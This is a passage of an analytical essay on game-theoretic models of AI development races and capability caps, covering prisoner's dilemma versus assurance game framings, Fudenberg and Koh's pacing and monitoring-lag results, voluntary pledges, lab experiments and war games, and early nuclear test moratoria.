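Roussel and colleagues think that states' perceived *C* is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.) This evidence shows that worry has spread, but it is weaker evidence of whether any government has passed the threshold. That depends on how its leaders compare a catastrophe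 with a rival's victory, and none of the cited polls asked about that.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reduce the dispute to one inequality. Two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*.

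When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*, the shared cost. If the gain exceeds *c*, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, joint restraint is also stable. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 25 produces an assurance game.

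Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues don't say that AGI must be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a race is always one possible outcome, however large *c* is, because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too. Roussel and colleagues instead get a pause that is best whatever the rival does, because in their model only the winner's safety matters and a careful state sometimes wins.

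Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put survival first. A state would then have reason to attack a rival that it saw was about to succeed. A system able to defeat a great power could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a handful of people the means to overthrow their own government. A state that believed all this would not want to build superintelligence if it were sure that nobody else would.

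Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, which is why they say that verification could be far from perfect. But choosing these numbers partly assumes the conclusion. Someone who accepts the military argument and gives much less weight to the three dangers would assign the lone racer more than 10, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

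In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It builds because it regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. It would decide not to build if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent, or if it believed that Chinese domination, though terrible, was less than half as bad as losing control.

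In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but reject its payoffs, because racing raises the risks, its advocates may overestimate the prize, and one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) adds cumulative existential risk to a similar game and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

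*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest test. If neither side builds, both get 0. Suppose a lone builder gets a prize worth *V* with probability 1 − *q* and suffers a catastrophe of size *D* with probability *q*. It prefers not to build if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*, which means *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *D*). Above that threshold, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, the chance of catastrophe has to be above 50 percent, as a commentator quoted in the post had claimed. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad, the chance only has to be above 10 percent.

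This test doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. A side can't lose to a rival that isn't building, so the fear of defeat doesn't turn an assurance game into a dilemma. But when defeat is worse, each side needs to be more confident that the other will cap before it is willing to cap itself. With a prize of 1, a catastrophe of −9 and *q* = 0.2, each side needs to be 44 percent sure if defeat is worth −1, and 71 percent sure if defeat is worth −5.

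In the models of Roussel and Abraham, the cost of defeat does affect the type of game, because somebody builds AI even when both sides show restraint, and a careful side may still lose. The answer therefore depends partly on the kind of cap. If both sides keep to a ban, neither can lose to the other, but if a cap only slows development, the race continues and each side still has a reason to cheat to finish first. Most of the caps that companies have proposed would only slow development.

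Companies also differ from states in what they can lose. A company that cares only about its own money loses no more in a catastrophe that kills everyone than in bankruptcy, so its *C* is 0 in the model by Roussel and colleagues. With evenly matched rivals and *σ* = 0.1, such a company would keep to a shared cap only if the loser could expect at least 61 percent of what the winner gets. But the people who run companies could also lose their lives. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, which would place them in an assurance game if they also thought a takeover more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Which game a company plays may therefore depend on whether its executives consider their own lives or only the company's money.

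### When the sides disagree about the danger

Most of these models give both sides the same view of the risk. Abraham and colleagues state this as an assumption and list differing perceptions among the factors they left out. If perceptions do differ, their inequality implies that a less worried country can cause a more worried one to race. Suppose that in the example above, where the threshold is 16, one country puts the shared cost at 25 and the other puts it at 10. The second country accelerates whatever the first does. The first would keep to the baseline if it expected the second to do so, but it expects the second to accelerate, so it accelerates too.

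The race can happen even if both countries put the cost at 25. If each believes the other's estimate is 10, each expects the other to accelerate, so both accelerate. Each is wrong only about its rival, and inspections of data centres wouldn't reveal the error before the race began. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states that recognised each other as rational might need little verification, because neither would have a reason to cheat. But each would also need to know how the other weighs a catastrophe against defeat.

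Unlike evidence about compliance, a test result that convinced both sides of the danger could therefore turn a dilemma into an assurance game by raising the lower estimate of *c*. Evidence that development was safer than feared would have the opposite effect and could break up a stable cap.

### What a single choice leaves out

When each side chooses only once, neither can respond to the other's breach. Real developers decide again with every training run, so a breach may bring only a few weeks' advantage before others respond. Models that follow the race over time, such as those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025), can include these responses, but restraint is not always the result.

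Most of the models of states also let a government only pause or race, not slow down a little as advocates of pacing propose. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, more safety work with development continuing, would be rational only in a narrow range of circumstances. The laboratories in Gan's model can choose any speed, but they choose only once, so none can start carefully and speed up when a rival gets close.

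In the models with more than two developers, the developers are nearly identical, and the models that compare catastrophe with defeat most carefully have only two players. There are many actual developers, and they disagree. Suppose five of them estimate the shared loss from racing at 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40, and each would keep a cap alongside careful rivals if its estimate were above 16. The first developer races, even though the average estimate of 25 suggests an assurance game. The other four then face the shared loss anyway, and each may do better by racing too. Holden Karnofsky describes a developer like the first when he remarks that some companies near the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. Better evidence about the other four would not change such a developer's choice.

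## Can the threat of a future race hold a cap in place?

A company may decide not to race if it expects its rival to respond by racing too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms that care only about profit, and can change speed at any moment, would keep to a safe pace without government enforcement. They find that the threat of a race can be enough, but only if the danger is large enough. Over a middle range of danger, it can be enough only if a breach is discovered quickly.

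### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying exactly on the threshold by advancing at speed *g*, so it is a cap that rises as safety improves.

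The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59 percent. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a second firm racing just behind doesn't increase it. During a pause, the hazard remains until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*.

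The value of a plan is its expected discounted profit divided by the firm's present rate of profit. Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk, so pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If both race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but face a constant hazard *λ* of ending, so racing is worth *R* = 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*).

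In general the hazard rises as a race runs further past the threshold, and then no formula for *R* is this simple. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth exactly what it is really worth:

effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

This measures only the danger to the firms' own profits. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would be easier to hold to a safe pace.

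### Three ranges of danger

Pacing gives up growth in return for safety. If both firms pace, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because it loses some progress of its own but is also spared some of its rival's. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. These two amounts turn out to be the boundaries between three regimes:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing by both is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
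- Between the two boundaries, racing by both and pacing by both are each stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable but racing by both is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The next table also sets *r* = 3 and shows one firm's value at three constant hazards, assuming both firms start at the threshold and never change speed.

| Hazard | Both pace | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races | Both race |
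|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer a race to joint pacing, so neither would want to enforce a cap. At 0.9 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.2 in an assurance game. But the prisoner's dilemma at 0.9 assumes that the firms cannot react to each other. If a rival would immediately race too, a firm that starts racing can expect 0.34 instead of 0.42. That is less than the 0.40 it gets by pacing, so the ability to respond makes restraint stable.

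The threat of a future race doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing is also stable under the same conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the leader slows to the safe pace while the rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units and the leader starts racing again. A leader that expects this won't slow down, because the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to it and racing from the start is worth 0.3448. If it instead expects the rival to settle at the safe pace after catching up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370, so the leader does better by slowing down.

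Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by spending a short time on the threshold even if its rival never slows. Permanent racing by both firms is therefore not stable, although they can still race if capability is already far past safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's constructed strategy, two firms with equal capability above the threshold wait for safety to catch up only if the wait is short enough. At a constant hazard of 0.9, their formulas give a limit of about 0.12 time units. Firms facing a longer wait prefer to race, because waiting would expose them to the risk without any growth to make up for it. A cap that companies would keep if they adopted it early may therefore fail if they adopt it late.

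Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing by both firms. The improvement is smaller if the hazard starts at zero and climbs steadily with distance, because faster safety progress then also makes the race less dangerous. In that case, a race can remain stable however close *g* comes to full speed.

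Firms also do not always prefer pacing. If they are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing past the safety threshold, each trusting the other to let it have its turn. An agreement that firms keep willingly might therefore still allow considerable danger.

### The threat to race forever

Two kinds of response can support pacing. In the milder one, if a firm breaks away, its rival races until it catches up, and both then return to the safe pace if they are close enough to it. In the harsher one, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms race forever after any departure.

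A threat deters a rival only if the firm making it would carry it out. The threat to race forever is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)*α*, however far the race goes, because a firm whose rival is racing then does best by racing too. No stable outcome is worse for either firm than a permanent race, so no other credible threat deters a breach more strongly. Under these conditions, permanent pacing is stable if and only if both firms prefer it to a permanent race. If the hazard is constant, the threat is credible up to (1 − *g*)*α* and unnecessary above it. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, a firm that raced past a pacing rival would get 0.37 instead of 0.40, even if the rival never punished it.

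In this model, the punisher's racing adds no danger as long as the other firm is ahead. In reality, a second dangerous system would probably bring risks of its own, such as another set of weights to steal. Those risks would weaken the threat by making the punisher more reluctant to race, though its racing would have to add quite a lot of danger before it preferred to stay slow.

A more serious difficulty is that once the race has started, both firms would do better to forget the breach and go back to pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, racing firms have only about a one-in-six chance of avoiding disaster for two time units, and in an endless race disaster is certain. Returning to pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm if they are still close to the threshold, against 0.34 for the race. But a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the cap. When breaches are visible at once, the milder response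 solves this problem, because the rival catches up and the firm that broke the cap gains no lasting advantage.

A cap enforced by a grim trigger also can't survive mistakes. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no false alarms, but real monitors raise them. If the chance of a false alarm were 2 percent a month, a cap that ended forever at the first alarm would have only a 48 percent chance of lasting three years. A practical agreement would need a way to investigate and repair an apparent breach, which would give a real offender more time to pull ahead.

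### How soon a breach has to come to light

Companies use their models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with a version in which a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L* and affects profits and risk only when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks the cap races for *L* time units before its rival finds out. By then it has gained a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps through the race that follows.

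Take the constant hazard of 0.9 again, with *r* = 3 and the other numbers as before. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. While the rival is still pacing, the value of the offender's future profit shrinks at a net rate of *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* = 2.4. Once the rival is racing, the rate is *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ* = 2.9, but profit starts from a higher level because of the lead. Adding the two periods gives the value of a breach:

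*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4*L*) ≈ 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4*L*).

A breach is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25, 0.395 with a lag of 0.5, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Its value reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, so the firms can keep the cap only if breaches are discovered within that time. At that lag, the offender's lead raises its profits by about 36 percent for as long as the race lasts.

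The limit depends heavily on the danger. The next table repeats the calculation for other constant hazards.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A firm that is frightened enough keeps to the safe pace even if no one is monitoring it, so good monitoring matters most when the firms see the danger as only just serious enough to justify a cap.

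These time units are not months, and nobody has fitted the model's numbers to real companies. A discount rate of 3 means that profit one time unit away is worth only 5 percent of profit today. If a firm discounted at 10 percent a year, one unit would last 30 years, but its profits in a full-speed race would then grow by only about 3 percent a year, which doesn't match any leading AI company. The model shows that there is a longest tolerable lag and what makes it longer or shorter, but it can't be used to determine whether two weeks or six months is soon enough.

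Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. Even a company that dislikes being watched might then gain by letting an evaluator in, because this would give its rivals a reason to hold back. Publishing benchmark scores at release wouldn't have this effect, since by then the model may have existed for months.

### News that a rival has stopped

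Delayed news of a stop can also hurt a company that stops in good faith, because its rival carries on until it hears. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines this with two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has built, but its profits fall as its rival improves. Fudenberg and Koh justify making the stop permanent by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure.

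If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, competition pushes capability only up to a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would never advance again. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, provided that each can see all the others.

The ceiling can fail when news of a stop is delayed. In the paper's numerical example, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, an endless race 1.18, and a stop that the rival never notices 0.74. An endless race is stable if news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive. If news is faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. This standard is undemanding because an endless race is so bad for both firms. At the example's hazard of 1, an average lag of 15 units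 leaves only a 1-in-16 chance that the news will arrive before the disaster, but a joint stop is valuable enough to make even that chance worth taking.

Even when news travels fast, each firm would like the other to stop first, since the one that continues longer gets the better technology. Both therefore continue past the ceiling for a while, and their average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

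A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Faster monitoring can then make matters worse before it makes them better. In the example, an agreed stopping date can be stable even if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent, provided that news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. With the same level of trust and a lag between roughly 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, a firm can risk stopping first, and cooperation becomes possible again.

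In the middle of that range, an agreed date can fail because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped carries too little risk. When news is slow, a firm that ignores the date and waits for proof faces a prolonged risk of disaster, so it does better to stop on time. When news is faster, waiting is less risky, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Going first and relying on the rival to follow makes sense only when news is faster still. Companies that trust each other very little could therefore find that a modest improvement in monitoring undermines an agreed date. The problem disappears with more trust, and in this example it would not arise if the chance that the rival is irrational were one in five.

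The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous after everyone stops, the danger's rate of growth restrains the firms, rather than its level. A high but steady danger then prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything anyway have little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### Waiting until a technology is better understood

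Time may also let developers learn how to use a technology safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can deploy a new technology now or wait until they know how to reduce its risks. A state that waits may lose to a rival that deploys first.

Whether a lagging state behaves more dangerously depends on how hostile it and its rival are and how far behind it is. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable, it holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid defeat is willing to cut corners, and the shared danger falls if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among human players. This is a problem for a leader that relies on the threat of a future race, because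 the threat works only if the rival believes it would lose more from a race than from continued pacing. A rival that expects pacing to leave it permanently second may not believe that.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can also tempt states to use the riskiest technologies, which they had been avoiding, by making them safer. Suppose a weak system carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and a powerful one 20 percent, and both states consider 20 percent too high. If research cuts the larger figure to 10 percent and both now deploy the powerful system, the research has raised the risk they run. Further progress would eventually make the powerful system safer than the weak one had been. Until then, a cap could stop the states from responding to each safety improvement by deploying more capable systems.

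A leader can offer a reward for restraint as well as threaten a race. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because a laggard that breaks it stops receiving the leader's discoveries. Withholding knowledge is a much safer punishment than a race, and both sides could restore the pact afterwards. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

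### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Another alternative to a general race is to penalize the offender. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that apply only to developers that have promised to take precautions. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs. In each round of a race, a developer either spends money and time on precautions or skips them and moves faster. The winner takes a large prize, but a developer that has skipped precautions may lose all its gains in a disaster.

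If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the outcome without pledges depends on the chance of disaster. Below about 33 percent, the developers as a group do better by being fast. Above about 78 percent, careful developers prevail without any help. Between those levels, the developers face a dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all were careful, but developers who skip precautions do better than those who take them, so others copy them.

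Han and colleagues then let each pair sign a pledge to be careful before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. If one developer signs and cheats, its partner can slow it down, but doing so also slows the partner. The most important strategy is to sign, to be careful if the partner signs too, to race if it doesn't, and to punish cheats. This is a conditional cap with a penalty for cheating. A developer that refuses to sign gains no advantage over a partner that follows this strategy, because the partner then races as well.

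This strategy becomes the most common one in the lower part of the dilemma range, and the pledges reduce unsafe development. They work best when punishing a cheat slows the punisher only a little. In one case, a penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7. In another, the punisher slows from 1 to 0, and some cheats survive in the population. If a regulator imposed the penalty, developers would not have to slow themselves to punish a cheat, and Han and colleagues find that pledges help in that case too.

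Their main reason for preferring pledges to a general penalty is that developers remain free not to sign. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and co-authors had studied both sanctions and rewards, and found that sanctioning all developers suppressed fast development even where speed benefited the group. That argument doesn't carry over well to catastrophic AI. A disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas the disasters that a capability cap is meant to prevent would hurt people who had no say. A developer may reasonably take a 30 percent risk with its own investment, but not with bystanders' lives.

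The pledges also depend on cheats being easy to identify, since a partner sees each unsafe round and can respond in the next. These developers are also all similarly connected. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later work in which some developers influence many more of their peers than others do. In that case, private and common interests conflict less, so there is less need for regulation.

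### How far the results apply to real developers

A two-company model makes the threat of a race look more effective than it would be with more companies. A race among five companies punishes the offender and the company that chose to respond, but also three others that did nothing wrong, and those three may press for the breach to go unanswered. A breach is also more likely with more companies. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the cap in a given year, the chance of a year without a breach would be 90 percent with two companies and 77 percent with five. The race that follows a breach would probably be more dangerous too, by the reasoning of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

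In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms agree about the danger, but real companies don't. Suppose one company puts the constant hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. Each decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate, so the second would cheat if the lag were above 0.09, and the first only if it were above 0.61. The monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter the less worried company. If that company put the hazard at 0.3, monitoring would be useless, because the company would welcome the race that was supposed to deter it.

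The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that real companies would not. Each could sincerely believe that it was at the threshold and its rival was above it, and a grim trigger would then start a race because of a disagreement about test results. If both set the threshold too high, they could keep their agreement and still face the danger it was meant to remove. A fixed limit on something easy to count, such as training compute, would avoid disputes over compliance, but the limit could still be too high to be safe.

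Perhaps the most important assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whether or not the firms race. If a cap frees staff and computing power for safety work, *g* should be higher while the cap lasts. In the numerical example, if safety advanced at 0.7 during pacing and at 0.5 during a race, the lowest constant hazard at which firms prefer joint pacing would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. But a cap could also slow safety work if researchers had to wait for more capable models to study. If pacing slowed safety progress to 0.2, the minimum hazard would rise to 0.8. If pacing stopped safety progress altogether, the firms would prefer a race even at a hazard of 0.9.

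Some safety knowledge also comes only from experience with deployed systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early in order to be first, but may also hold back too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. A company that holds back for this reason is waiting for someone else to take the risk, even though it looks restrained. If its rivals adopted the same cap and deployed nothing new, it would not get the information it was waiting for. A cap that allowed small, supervised deployments and required companies to share what they learned would give them less reason to wait for one another and would keep the safety threshold moving.

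## What do experiments and past limits on other technologies show?

The models in the last two sections predict what players will do if they calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying people to play such games, and there are a few historical cases in which governments limited themselves while others could go ahead. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, so its value depends on how closely the situations of these players and governments resemble those of AI companies.

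### Groups facing a shared disaster

Manfred Milinski and co-authors published the best-known experiment of this kind, the collective-risk game, in 2008. Six students each received €40 and played ten rounds. In each round, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, an equal share of which was €20 each, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability they knew from the start.

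| Chance of losing everything | Average payoff if all pay €20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players did better when their group failed to reach the target if the risk was only 10 percent. With a 90 percent risk, they were in an assurance game, in which anyone who expected the others to pay their share did best by paying too. Half of the groups facing that risk still failed.

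Players who can talk do much better if they know how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. In some groups, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had contributed.

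| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Groups that avoided disaster | Average contribution (chips) | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how many chips would prevent it. If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have given 15 each, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they are in a prisoner's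 dilemma in which each wants somebody else to buy it.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten removed the danger and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same games. But Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known and that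 groups generally did worse when it was uncertain. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

AI developers don't know at what capability a catastrophe becomes likely, so each can reason that its own next model probably won't cause one. Writing an exact number into an agreement doesn't solve this. If a cap is set at 10²⁷ calculations and the danger could begin anywhere within a thousandfold range, a company that goes slightly over the cap probably won't cause a catastrophe. The other parties therefore have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

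A larger catastrophe can offset some of the uncertainty. The formula implies that even a range of 100 chips would have allowed cooperation if each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, though nobody tested a loss of that size. Cooperation was easier for the students than for AI companies in another respect, because a student who contributed nothing saved at most €11, while a company that breaks a cap may also take its rivals' customers.

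### People playing an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited about 340 people online and paired them as rival companies in a game. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. At the end, the player in front won a prize of 100 units, or the two shared it if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the pair.

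These rules make a small breach very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who keeps choosing Safe, wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk and can expect about 99 units.

Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. For players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, and those who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it.

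Players therefore matched each other's behavior without agreeing to, which is what a conditional cap relies on, but the same habit spreads carelessness after a single breach. The researchers found these patterns only when they explored the data afterwards, and they don't treat them as proof of cause and effect. A player's recklessness could also ruin only that player, so the experiment can show how competition tempts people, but not how company heads would weigh a disaster that they share with everyone.

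### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but nothing strongly predicted its choices, whereas people reacted mainly to their rivals. Small changes in the prompt could reverse a pattern. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, but the reverse was true when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk.

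A model may also make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. When the researchers quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

A researcher could thus make the simulated industry careful or reckless by choosing a different model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent among 25 models that played 38 standard games. The least cooperative was GPT-5 Nano, which had been the most cautious player in the AI race game, so a model's conduct in one game is a poor guide to its conduct in another. Such simulations are very weak evidence about companies run by people, but they may be more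 relevant if companies let AI agents negotiate for them.

### The Intelligence Rising war game

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams play two governments and two technology companies on the way to very advanced AI. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others' and can keep moves secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, summarise 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

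When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both sides. Teams that did sign hasty agreements often defected in the closing minutes. In one typical move, a company signed a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. The best outcomes came when teams recognized the problem early, spent years building trust, and agreed to treaties with rigorous verification.

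The war game is useful for discovering moves that a two-player model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's research or signing an agreement in bad faith, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would happen. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the races partly a result of the rules. The same people designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. Players who know that the game is about to end also have less reason to keep a promise than a company that expects to be in business next year.

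### Two halts to nuclear testing

Governments have faced real versions of this choice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, soon after talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes the moratorium as informal. Each side refrained while the others did, and no treaty defined a breach. President Eisenhower let two Soviet tests pass in the first days, and the moratorium continued. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, and promised only to announce any resumption beforehand.

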